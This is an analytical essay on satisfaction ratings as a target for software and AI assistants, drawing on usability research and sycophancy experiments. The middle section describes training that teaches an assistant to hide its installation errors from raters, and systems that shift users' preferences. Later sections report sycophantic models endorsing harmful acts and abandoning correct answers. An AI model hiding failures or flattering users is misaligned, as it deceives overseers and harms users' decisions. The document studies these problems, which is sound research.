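Suppose a company builds ten versions of an assistant and keeps the one that users rate highest. Suppose also that ratings and true value are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that a straight line describes the relation between them, with correlation r. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A version whose rating is one standard deviation above average is, on average, only r standard deviations above average in value. So:

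expected gain in value = r × 1.54

Hornbæk and Law's *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007) reports a correlation of 0.16 between satisfaction and how effectively people completed tasks, and Gelderman found a correlation of 0.42 between managers' satisfaction and performance.

| Correlation | Gain in rating | Gain in value | Chance that the winner is worse than an average version |
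|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.54 | 0.25 | about 40% |
| 0.42 | 1.54 | 0.65 | about 25% |

Choosing by ratings is better than choosing at random, which would gain a company nothing and leave it with a 50 percent chance of ending up below average. But at a correlation of 0.16, five sixths of the apparent improvement comes from things that raise ratings without raising value.

Testing more versions widens the gap between the top version's rating and its value. The best-rated of a thousand versions has a rating 3.24 standard deviations above average, but at r = 0.16 its expected value is only 0.52 above. Still, value never falls on average in this model, however many versions the company tests. Selection on a noisy measure can explain why the chosen version is less valuable than its rating suggests, but it can't by itself explain overoptimization, in which value eventually drops, as researchers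 have measured in training experiments. Value drops only if the relation between rating and value breaks down among extreme cases. For instance, a little reassurance might make an answer both nicer and more useful, while a lot of it leaves less room for the advice.

Defenders can fairly reply that a gain of 0.25 standard deviations is decent for a nearly free signal. They can also try to raise r, the correlation between satisfaction and value. Averaging over more raters removes errors that come from individual whims, but not the error caused by a flattering phrase that everybody likes. Adding a different measure may work better. If two measures each correlate 0.42 with value and their errors are unrelated, their average correlates about 0.55 with value, and picking the best of ten by that average gains 0.84 standard deviations instead of 0.65.

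However, the company is choosing among systems, so it needs the correlation between systems' average ratings and their average value, and neither 0.16 nor 0.42 is really that number. Hornbæk and Law calculated correlations at the most detailed level their data allowed, often one person's result on one task or with one interface. In Gelderman's study, each manager rated whatever system they had. Correlations like these mix differences between systems with differences between people, so they can be very different from the correlation between system averages.

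For example, suppose the system accounts for 16 percent of the variation in people's ratings and 16 percent of the variation in their performance, and better systems raise both. The rest comes from differences between people, and generous raters are no more skilled than harsh ones. The correlation across people is then 0.16. But if a company averages over thousands of users of each system, the personal differences cancel out and the correlation across systems is close to 1. The system with the highest ratings would then also be the best, or nearly the best, for performance.

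The opposite can also happen if confident people are both skilled and generous with their ratings. If skill and generosity were correlated strongly enough (about 0.69, with the other figures unchanged), the correlation across people would be 0.42 even if the best-liked systems were the worst ones. The table therefore shows how the arithmetic works and is not an estimate for any real product.

The evidence closest to what the company needs is an older review by Nielsen and Levy, which Hornbæk and Law describe. The review covered 57 studies, and in about three quarters of cases users preferred the interface with which they performed best. This is encouraging for defenders of satisfaction, although it shows only which interface won, not by how much.

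### Ten units of effort

The selection model assumes that the ten versions already exist. But a company that knows it will be judged on ratings also builds its versions differently, and an argument from the economics of employment can be used to predict how.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drop whatever the test doesn't cover, such as curiosity and spoken communication, and would rather pay a plain salary. The paper shows under what conditions a plain salary is better.

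Suppose a software developer has ten units of effort to divide between pleasing users, through tone and agreement, and substance, such as checking facts. Each unit put into pleasing users adds 3 points to the product's rating, and each unit put into substance adds 2. Although users reward substance, a developer who wants the highest rating puts all ten units into pleasing them, for a rating of 30, compared with 25 for an even split. Suppose also that the product's value to users is the units of pleasing multiplied by the units of substance, because people ignore a correct answer they can't stand reading. The top-rated product then has a value of 0, compared with 25 for the even split.

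Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is more extreme, because nobody can measure the important task at all. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. The model assumes that a job done with no care is worthless, that an hour on either task costs the builder the same, and that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus. A bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to spend every hour on finishing on time. The best contract pays a fixed sum and asks the builder to divide the time sensibly.

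In less extreme cases some reward for the measured task may be worthwhile. If the measure is accurate, or the worker doesn't mind risk, their formula amounts to this:

best reward per unit of measured work = its own value − the value of the unmeasured work it displaces

Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 1 and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 2. If each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best reward is 1 − (0.5 × 2), or zero. If it displaces more than half a unit, the best reward is negative. If measured work instead makes unmeasured work easier, so that each unit adds half a unit of unmeasured work, the best reward rises to 2.

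This last possibility is the most promising one for defenders. A clearly organized answer is easier to like and to check, so some of the effort that pleases users also improves the substance. Defenders can also dispute the constant returns in the ten-unit example, since the tenth compliment in a conversation is unlikely to please as much as the first. If the rating depends on the square root of each kind of effort, with the same 3-to-2 advantage for pleasing, the developer puts about seven units into pleasing and three into substance. The developer still favors pleasing, but neglects substance entirely only under the rather artificial assumption of constant returns.

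Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other remedies, including weaker rewards and splitting the tasks between workers. A company can make one team responsible for ratings and another for accuracy, though both teams are still working on the same answer. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to report satisfaction without training on it. The builder works carefully on a fixed wage because they were already willing to work. A language model has to learn to work carefully from another part of its training, such as good examples to imitate or tests that a program can check.

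### Another handful of chips

The arguments so far assume that users have one consistent set of wants, which ratings measure badly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers users whose own wants conflict. For example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host, who only wants the guest to be happy, refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model is not trying to exploit anyone, but it goes wrong by inferring what people want from what they do.

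Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as the user's real interest. The user looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing what is likely to happen.

Four quantities determine the result. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested. And p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. For users who open the app, the averages are:

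net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items the user went on to watch anyway. Let W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

| Content | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
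|---|---|---|
| Starting point, p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer, p = 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish, p = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still, p = 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Even more moreish, p = 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 can't tell from that alone whether it has helped the user or taken away most of the benefit. If the platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero net benefit. Making the content slightly more moreish than that causes the user to quit abruptly, after a long period of apparently steady improvement.

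This also shows that being able to leave gives users little protection. In the model, they leave only when the service makes them worse off than having no service, so the threat of losing them keeps the net benefit from falling below zero but does nothing to keep it at 5.

Defenders of engagement can answer that moreish content is often better, and the model allows for that. Suppose v is 1.5 when p is zero and rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the net benefit climbs from 5 to 6 and sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11. Beyond that, sessions keep lengthening, to a maximum of almost 19 items at a p of about 0.9, but the net benefit falls to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net benefit only up to a point, and session length doesn't show where that point is.

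All this is an argument against relying on clicks and watch time. It is closer to an argument for satisfaction surveys, because the platform could ask the reflective self directly, as YouTube roughly tries to do with its star ratings. The case is weaker for a button that people press halfway through a session, when the impulsive self may be pressing it. The model also depends on the assumption that the reflective self is the one to please. Someone who says in a survey that they want fewer silly videos might be describing their real preference, or might just feel guilty about a harmless pleasure.

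### Rating before the result is in

Even a reflective user can't judge consequences that haven't happened yet. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to refinance a mortgage can rate the answer within seconds but may not find out for years whether it was right. Users may also not see everything they need to judge an answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT searching the web, where the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the pages the model read.

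Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose that a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5 to the user, skipping the installation is worth 0, and a failed installation with the error hidden is worth −6, because the user will waste an afternoon finding out. The rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the package, the assistant either skipped it or hid a failure. A trusting rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 percent values that log at −0.6, higher than a log with a visible error at −5, so training on this rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide its errors. A rater who puts the chance at 90 percent values the log at −5.4, lower than one with a visible error, so training on that rater's choices doesn't reward hiding errors.

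Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. How good a behaviour looks to raters equals how good it is, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. If the behaviour that looks best isn't the best one, it looks better than the best one but is worse, so its appearance must be more inflated relative to its quality. Either raters overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less because the assistant has put effort into making a good impression at the expense of the work, which they call overjustification. A doctoral student overjustifies by using the whole weekly meeting to prove how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan the next week. "Deceptive" describes the effect on raters, and the proof doesn't require any intention to mislead.

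The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that raters choose according to the value they expect given what they believe. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect real problems to be at least as bad. The most direct remedy is to show raters everything, though this is hard when an assistant has read 60 web pages. In the model, if raters see everything, enough comparisons provide all the information about their values that training needs.

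Another remedy is a training method that accounts for what raters can and can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, no number of ratings could show how much the user minds errors being hidden, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide them.

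A defender of satisfaction could reply that companies should ask for ratings later, a week or a year after giving advice, when users know how things turned out. This would deal with much of the problem, at least where users can trace the outcome to the advice. But a year with an assistant can also change what users want, and they would then rate the advice by different standards.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards, so ten exposures total +800. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each made by his standards at the time, will convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. Every rating after the first will be positive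 and sincere.

The example assumes that the system can change Bob and that training counts rewards far enough ahead to include the gains from changing him. An algorithm that counted only his next reaction would score the first exposure at −100 and avoid it. Shortening the horizon therefore helps in this case, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

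Training on users' original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a man named Charlie approves of at the start and then holds to it. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. People often go to therapists and teachers to change. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who hates opera, goes to a few performances and ends up grateful, so they aren't enough on their own to determine whether the system should satisfy Bob as he was before or after his preferences changed.

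Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count when they change over time. Some reward influence that people would object to. Others are so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action is to do nothing. A defender of satisfaction as a target can reasonably reply that any target based on people's wishes has this problem, because it must specify when those wishes count. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of which wishes count, people manage to help friends whose wishes change. But friends have little to gain from making someone easier to please, while training an assistant on a user's later approval rewards it for doing so.

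## Workplace software: ratings compared with measured performance

How much a developer gains by pursuing higher ratings depends on how closely ratings follow results. Office software is a good test of this because people use it for tasks with costs, deadlines and right answers. As late as 1990, nobody had explicitly tested the link, according to Weill and Baroudi's *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Firm Performance and System Success*, which compared firms' results with their managers' satisfaction.

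### Satisfied managers and profitable firms

Weill and Baroudi sent questionnaires to the chief executive, the controller (who runs the accounts) and the production manager at each of 319 manufacturing firms, and 219 managers at 92 firms replied. Each rated their firm's computing as a whole on the 13-factor UIS form. The controllers also looked up profits, sales and staff numbers in company records.

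Firms with more satisfied managers did slightly better. These firms also had somewhat fewer employees per million dollars of sales, with a correlation of −0.26. Satisfaction correlated 0.13 with sales growth and 0.15 with return on assets (pre-tax profit divided by the value of everything the firm owns), so it accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in return on assets. Weill and Baroudi also counted up to three managers from one firm as separate cases, although each firm had only one profit figure, so the evidence is weaker than the number of replies suggests.

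Managers at the same firm hardly agreed about its systems. Their agreement was 0.035 on a scale where 1 would mean that the three were interchangeable as raters. Managers' satisfaction tended to vary with the figures they were responsible for. Production managers' satisfaction correlated −0.45 with staffing and almost not at all with return on assets (0.04), while controllers' satisfaction correlated 0.24 with return on assets and not at all with growth. Averaging the ratings can hide such differences. At firms with higher sales, chief executives were less satisfied and production managers were more satisfied, but the correlation between sales and satisfaction for all managers together was −0.01.

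Gelderman reported a correlation of 0.42, which looks much stronger. He wrote to 1,024 Dutch managers, information managers and controllers and got 170 usable replies, about 100 of which included both a satisfaction score and a performance score. For the performance score, respondents rated their own unit on a set of standard questions and two that Gelderman added about revenues and profit. In his detailed results, satisfaction correlated 0.44 with the standard questions, 0.33 with the two financial questions and 0.46 with all the questions combined.

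This was an improvement on several earlier surveys, which had asked users whether the system helped their performance, a question close to asking whether they were satisfied. But in Gelderman's survey the same person still answered both sets of questions, and he acknowledged that this may have inflated the result. Weill and Baroudi's data suggest by how much. They had also asked managers to rate their firm against its closest competitors, and satisfaction correlated 0.29 with that rating, about twice as much as with return on assets. The rating itself correlated only 0.22 with return on assets. Part of Gelderman's 0.42 is probably due to some managers answering both sets of questions more positively than others.

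Gelderman also measured use in four ways, including hours per week, and none of them correlated significantly with performance. His survey suggests that asking managers whether they like a system is a better guide to performance than counting how often they open it. He warned against extending this finding to websites and other systems for the general public, where use might still be the better measure.

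Neither survey can show why satisfied managers work at better-performing firms. Weill and Baroudi offered three explanations. Good systems may please managers and help them make better decisions. Successful firms may have more money to spend on systems. Or managers at successful firms may be content with everything, including the software, in what psychologists call a halo effect.

A halo effect alone could produce correlations of this size. Suppose 100 firms use identical software, half of them are prosperous, and one manager at each is asked about the software. If 30 of the 50 managers at prosperous firms are satisfied with it, and 20 of the 50 at struggling firms, satisfaction correlates 0.20 with prosperity even though the software is the same everywhere. That correlation is higher than the one Weill and Baroudi found for profits.

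They wrote that they "CANNOT" say higher satisfaction leads to better performance, and suspected a circular mixture of all three explanations. A company that wants to use satisfaction as a target needs to know how much each explanation contributes. Under the first, better software raises both satisfaction and profit. Under the third, the company could spend heavily on pleasing its managers and earn nothing from it. Even the first explanation concerns systems that nobody had designed to score well on a UIS form. To learn the effect of deliberately raising satisfaction, researchers have to raise it and measure whether performance changes too.

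### What changes satisfaction in the laboratory

Szajna and Scamell (1993) reported that unrealistic expectations affected how users felt about a system but not how well they performed with it. *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* describes a similar pattern among people using decision support systems, which are programs that help managers compare options. People who expected more success were more satisfied, in a better mood, and less inclined to think further before making their final decision, but their decisions were no better.

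A developer could therefore raise satisfaction just by raising expectations. This may not work for long if users can see the promises were false, but many users of a planning tool never find out what a different plan would have earned.

Yuthas and Eining (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Measurements of Information System Effectiveness*, had people manage inventory with a computerized accounting system, and varied the task's complexity and the feedback they received. Satisfaction and use were both closely related to decision quality, but not closely enough, in Yuthas and Eining's judgment, for either to replace it as a measure. The changes in feedback and complexity also affected satisfaction, use and decision quality differently, so satisfaction is not a safe guide to whether such a change improves decisions.

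In what-if analysis, a planner enters a possible plan, sees the projected result, then revises the plan and tries again. Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991), in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, tested it on a simulated production scheduling task. It improved performance for about half of the participants and worsened it for the rest, yet all but one believed it had helped them. Many still believed this after seeing results that showed they had done worse. Davis and colleagues attribute the mistaken belief to an illusion of control, in which testing alternatives leads people to overestimate how much it improves the outcome. Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994) returned to the gap between performance and belief in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, and researchers have since found similar misjudgements among users of AI tools.

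In a satisfaction survey, nearly all of these participants would have called the tool a success. Surveying more people would not have shown whom the tool helped and whom it harmed, because nearly everyone would have given the same answer.

People can also fail to notice how much software helps them. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* reports laboratory experiments on dividing a sales force's effort and choosing which customers to target. People with a high-quality decision support system built around a marketing model made objectively better decisions than people who had only Microsoft Excel, but their own evaluations did not fully reflect the improvement. The paper concludes that such systems may help managers substantially more than managers realize. One possible reason is that much of a model's processing is hidden from the user, while what-if analysis keeps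 the user busy, but neither experiment tested that comparison.

A company that selected tools by ratings could therefore keep the what-if feature, which harmed half its users, and drop the marketing model, which helped.

### Preference and speed in usability tests

Usability researchers can compare ratings with performance more easily than people who study whole firms, because they can give someone a task, time it, count the errors and then ask what the person thought of the interface. In *Measuring usability*, Nielsen and Levy (1994) found that users preferred the interface with which they performed best in about three quarters of cases. They could not determine the size of the differences because the original papers rarely published enough statistics.

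A simple formula helps to compare such a count with the correlations in other studies. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, and a straight line describes the relation between them, then

chance that the better-rated of two also performs better = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of zero gives 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. Agreement in three quarters of cases corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, if each study compared two interfaces. That is a strong relationship, yet a developer who always chose the preferred interface would still pick the slower or more error-prone one a quarter of the time. Nielsen himself later told designers not to listen to users and to watch what they do instead, a line that MeasuringU's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* quotes as typical of the profession's distrust of ratings.

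Other researchers found much less agreement. *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures* (Kissel, 1995) found only a weak relation between ratings and performance, and this relation depended on users' computer experience. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) had 87 people solve 20 information retrieval tasks about programming problems. The time they took had almost no correlation with the quality of their solutions. Drawing on this experiment and a selection of published papers, the researchers argued that studies should measure effectiveness (whether people get it right), efficiency (how quickly) and satisfaction separately, and not assume that one predicts the others.

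Hornbæk and Law then collected raw data so they could calculate correlations that the published papers had left out. They identified 386 suitable papers from 2003 to 2005, wrote to the researchers and obtained 73 usable data sets. In the 39 data sets that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, the average correlation between the two was 0.164, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.23. The correlation between efficiency and satisfaction was a little higher, at 0.196.

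The relationship between performance and satisfaction was much more consistent in direction than in size. In 86 percent of the 39 studies, people who did better were at least slightly more satisfied. Error rates averaged about 13 percent on the interfaces people preferred and 18 percent on the others, and the preferred interfaces were about 20 percent faster. These differences are useful to someone choosing an interface, even though a single person's rating is a weak predictor of how well that person did.

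People were not much better at judging their own performance when asked about it directly. Six of the studies compared people's opinions of their accuracy with their actual accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, and their average, 0.22, was not reliably different from zero. The average was also not reliably different from zero in the five studies that compared people's impressions of speed with measured time.

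### Why the correlations differ

Two years later, *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) reported much higher correlations. It used data from 90 usability tests conducted between 1983 and 2008 with 2,286 people in total and a median of ten per test. Companies ran most of the tests on their own products, such as printers, accounting software and websites. Ratings given straight after a task correlated 0.51 with whether people had completed it, while ratings given at the end of the whole test correlated only 0.24 with completion. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021), a handbook chapter, still contrasts the weak correlations in published research with the strong ones in industrial tests.

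The table lists the main results in order of size and converts each correlation using the formula above. The conversion is rough, especially for yes-or-no results such as whether someone completed a task.

| Study | When or how people gave ratings | Measure of performance | Correlation | Chance that the better-rated of two also did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weill and Baroudi | UIS form | Return on assets, from company records | 0.15 | 55% |
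| Hornbæk and Law | Mostly once or twice per person | Errors, completion and other measures of effectiveness | 0.16 | 55% |
| Sauro and Lewis | At the end of the test | Task completion | 0.24 | 58% |
| Gelderman | Satisfaction questionnaire | Revenues and profit, as rated by the respondent | 0.33 | 61% |
| Gelderman | Satisfaction questionnaire | General performance of the unit, as rated by the respondent | 0.44 | 65% |
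| Sauro and Lewis | After each task | Task completion | 0.51 | 67% |

Gelderman's figures are fairly high partly because his respondents supplied both numbers. Sauro and Lewis's tests recorded completion independently of the ratings, so their 0.51 may well be due to the timing of the question instead. Someone who has just failed to submit an expense report still has that failure in mind. Sauro and Lewis suggest that a rating given at the end of the session may also reflect the brand, past experience with the product, or an unusually good or bad first or last task.

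Timing matters less than the contrast between 0.51 and 0.24 suggests. The 0.51 is an average over seven ways of calculating the correlation. End-of-test ratings allow only one of these, which compares each person's average performance with that person's rating. Calculated that way, the correlation for post-task ratings is 0.42. The 0.51 and 0.24 also come from partly different tests. Among 325 people for whom Sauro and Lewis had every measure, completion correlated modestly better with ratings after each task (0.43) than with ratings at the end (0.35). The two kinds of rating correlated more strongly with each other (0.64) than either did with completion.

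Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, illustrate how ratings collected later can mislead. Their participants looked up information through linked web pages, online keyword search, cross-referenced paper documents and indexed paper documents. Keyword search took an average of 107 seconds and the paper index 105, yet on the final questionnaire people rated search 6.9 for speed and the index 4.3. They also rated themselves more accurate online, although accuracy was between 76 and 78 percent in all four conditions. The ratings matched the designer's predictions better than they matched the measured times, so the questionnaire alone would have led Raghavan and Perlman to conclude that the designer's intuition was right.

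While working, the same people were noticeably more confident when their answers were correct. But they were asked then how sure they were of an answer, and later about speed, accuracy and usability in general. Because both the question and the timing changed, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

The correlation between ratings and performance also depends on how researchers average their data. Sauro and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.42 when they compared different people on the same task, and 0.63 when they compared one person's results on different tasks. It was 0.68 when they compared each task's average rating with the share of people who completed it, which largely cancelled out personal differences. *Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times*, another analysis of business software, modelled the distribution of completion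 times on each of 68 tasks, and the model explained 66.5 percent of the variation in satisfaction between tasks. Average ratings are evidently quite a good guide to which tasks users find difficult.

Measurement error pulls correlations down even when the underlying relationship is strong. If reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the performance measure)

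Hornbæk and Law found that questionnaires made up for a single study had an average reliability of 0.74. If that were the only source of noise, the true correlation would be only 0.19 rather than the 0.164 they observed, so unreliable questionnaires can't explain the weak result. Noise in the performance measure might explain more of it, because one person's success or failure on one task is a poor measure of how well an interface works. If the performance measure's reliability were 0.3, correcting for noise in both measures would give a true correlation of about 0.35. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has established the right figure for their mixture of studies. Galletta and Lederer had also cautioned in 1989 that people's answers to satisfaction questionnaires are unstable.

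The kind of task probably matters most. The companies in Sauro and Lewis's data mainly tested routine jobs with a clear end, such as entering a social security number or putting paper in a printer, where users can generally tell whether they have succeeded. The published studies that Hornbæk and Law analysed also included editing code and writing essays, where users can finish satisfied despite leaving in a bug or a bad argument. Sauro and Lewis similarly point out that users may not notice errors in the final result, in which case those errors can't lower their ratings.

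Hornbæk and Law found weaker correlations when researchers used more demanding measures of the outcome, such as the quality of the work instead of the number of wrong clicks. They found no sign that correlations were weaker for complex tasks than for simple ones. Most studies didn't use demanding measures. Only five assessed quality and one used an expert's judgement, while 35 counted errors. A correlation based on errors that users notice as they work is likely to overstate how well satisfaction indicates the quality of what they produce.

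This evidence also has a gap for anyone choosing between products. Nearly all of Sauro and Lewis's data sets came from tests of one product, so their correlations describe differences between people and between tasks. Nielsen and Levy's review did compare interfaces, but no one had yet selected those interfaces for their ratings.

### Task-technology fit

Goodhue's idea of asking users how well a system fits their tasks, instead of how they feel about it, became the field's proposed solution. *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems* (1995) calls this task-technology fit, the degree to which a system's features match what users need for their tasks.

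The proposal depends on two claims, that better fit leads to better performance and that users can judge fit. A survey of 259 users at nine companies strongly supported the second claim. Testing the first required measuring performance. In *User evaluations of IS as surrogates for objective performance*, Goodhue, Klein and March (2001) found almost no earlier research that had explicitly tested users' evaluations against measured performance. They ran a controlled experiment with carefully validated questions about fit and two objective measures of performance. The ratings were significantly related to only one of the two measures.

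The repair gave the field a clearer reason to expect a link between ratings and performance, and some evidence for one, but a company could not safely rely on ratings without testing performance. Goodhue and colleagues suggest that the link may be stronger when users receive feedback on how they are doing. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* recommends showing managers the likely business outcomes of their options. Feedback could plausibly strengthen the link, because ratings followed performance well when users could see whether a task had worked. But in Davis and colleagues' experiment, participants received feedback and many still believed in the tool that had made their results worse.

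Users can answer even specific questions incorrectly, as Raghavan and Perlman's participants did when asked about speed. A user can check whether a report includes last week's deliveries, but a manager who has just divided up a sales force can't see what a different split would have earned, however carefully the question is worded.

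## Experiments with people using AI assistants

Most of the evidence from offices concerns software that nobody had adjusted to please its users. Researchers can adjust a chatbot with a few lines in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the user doesn't see. They tell the model to agree more or criticize more, then randomly assign people to the different versions. They can record how people rate each version and how it affects their decisions, writing or exam results. Most of these experiments concern sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when accuracy or the user's interests call for something else.

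### Siding with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI assistants side with their users. They gave 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11,587 messages in which people ask for advice or describe something they have done or might do. On general requests for advice, people had endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The models did so 48 percentage points more often, or about 87 percent of the time. (The article's wording, "48% higher", could be read as a ratio, which would give 58 percent, but its chart labels each bar with the difference from 39 percent.) The models' rate excludes replies that took no clear side, and a typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests.

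The models also backed 51 percent of people whom a Reddit forum on personal disputes had judged to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47 percent of statements describing deception, illegal acts or other harmful behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them, as the forum had, that they were in the wrong. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version, in points on a seven-point scale.

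| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

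A company that chose between the two versions based on user satisfaction would keep the one that left people less willing to apologize. The difference also appeared in people's messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

It is harder to say whether support harmed these users. The forum's verdict is a rough standard for judging the imagined disputes, but the live chats have no comparable standard. Some of those 800 people were presumably right to be angry, and a chatbot that nudged them toward an apology may have given them worse advice than one that supported them.

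In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the reply influenced both groups' judgement of the dispute equally.

None of the three experiments had a neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as mild support. The results therefore don't show whether the agreeable chatbot made people less willing to make amends or the critical one made them more willing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, as reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the agreeable version did not blame the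 other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but much of the gap they found may have come from the critical chatbot persuading people to make amends. Whichever chatbot caused the gap, a company that chooses between the two by user ratings ends up with the agreeable one, which leads to fewer apologies.

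### The default assistant

A company would more likely compare a new version with its existing assistant. Hall and Hart made this kind of comparison in an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model without special instructions.

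People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and notes that Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

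The users' answers conflict here. The validating chatbot would have won if users were asked only whether they enjoyed the conversation, and the challenging one if they were asked only whether they learned anything. Both answers are self-reports made at the same moment. Following Goodhue's earlier advice to ask about something more specific than satisfaction would have changed the winner, although feeling that one has learned something is not the same as having learned it.

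Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The baseline had no special instructions. They told an objective version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a soft-sycophantic version to affirm first and raise concerns gently, and a hard-sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong. In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions (content moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics) with one version. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback.

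Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions on standard benchmarks without participants. All four scored between 53 and 54 percent on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

| Version | Accuracy after pushback | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (five-point scale) | Discussions that changed the person's opinion | Average improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
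|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 38.9% | 0.24 |

People were less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. Its average rating was still fairly high, at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. They also found it less respectful than the other three versions and trusted it less than the baseline, although it was by far the most likely to stick to a correct answer.

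Between the baseline and the hard-sycophantic version, accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6 to 8.7 percent, but satisfaction hardly changed. With about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point, but Hall and Hart also found similar ratings for the ordinary model and the validating one. If ratings do flatten out beyond the ordinary model's level of agreeableness, a company has little to gain from making its assistant more agreeable, but it also couldn't tell from the ratings that it had done so.

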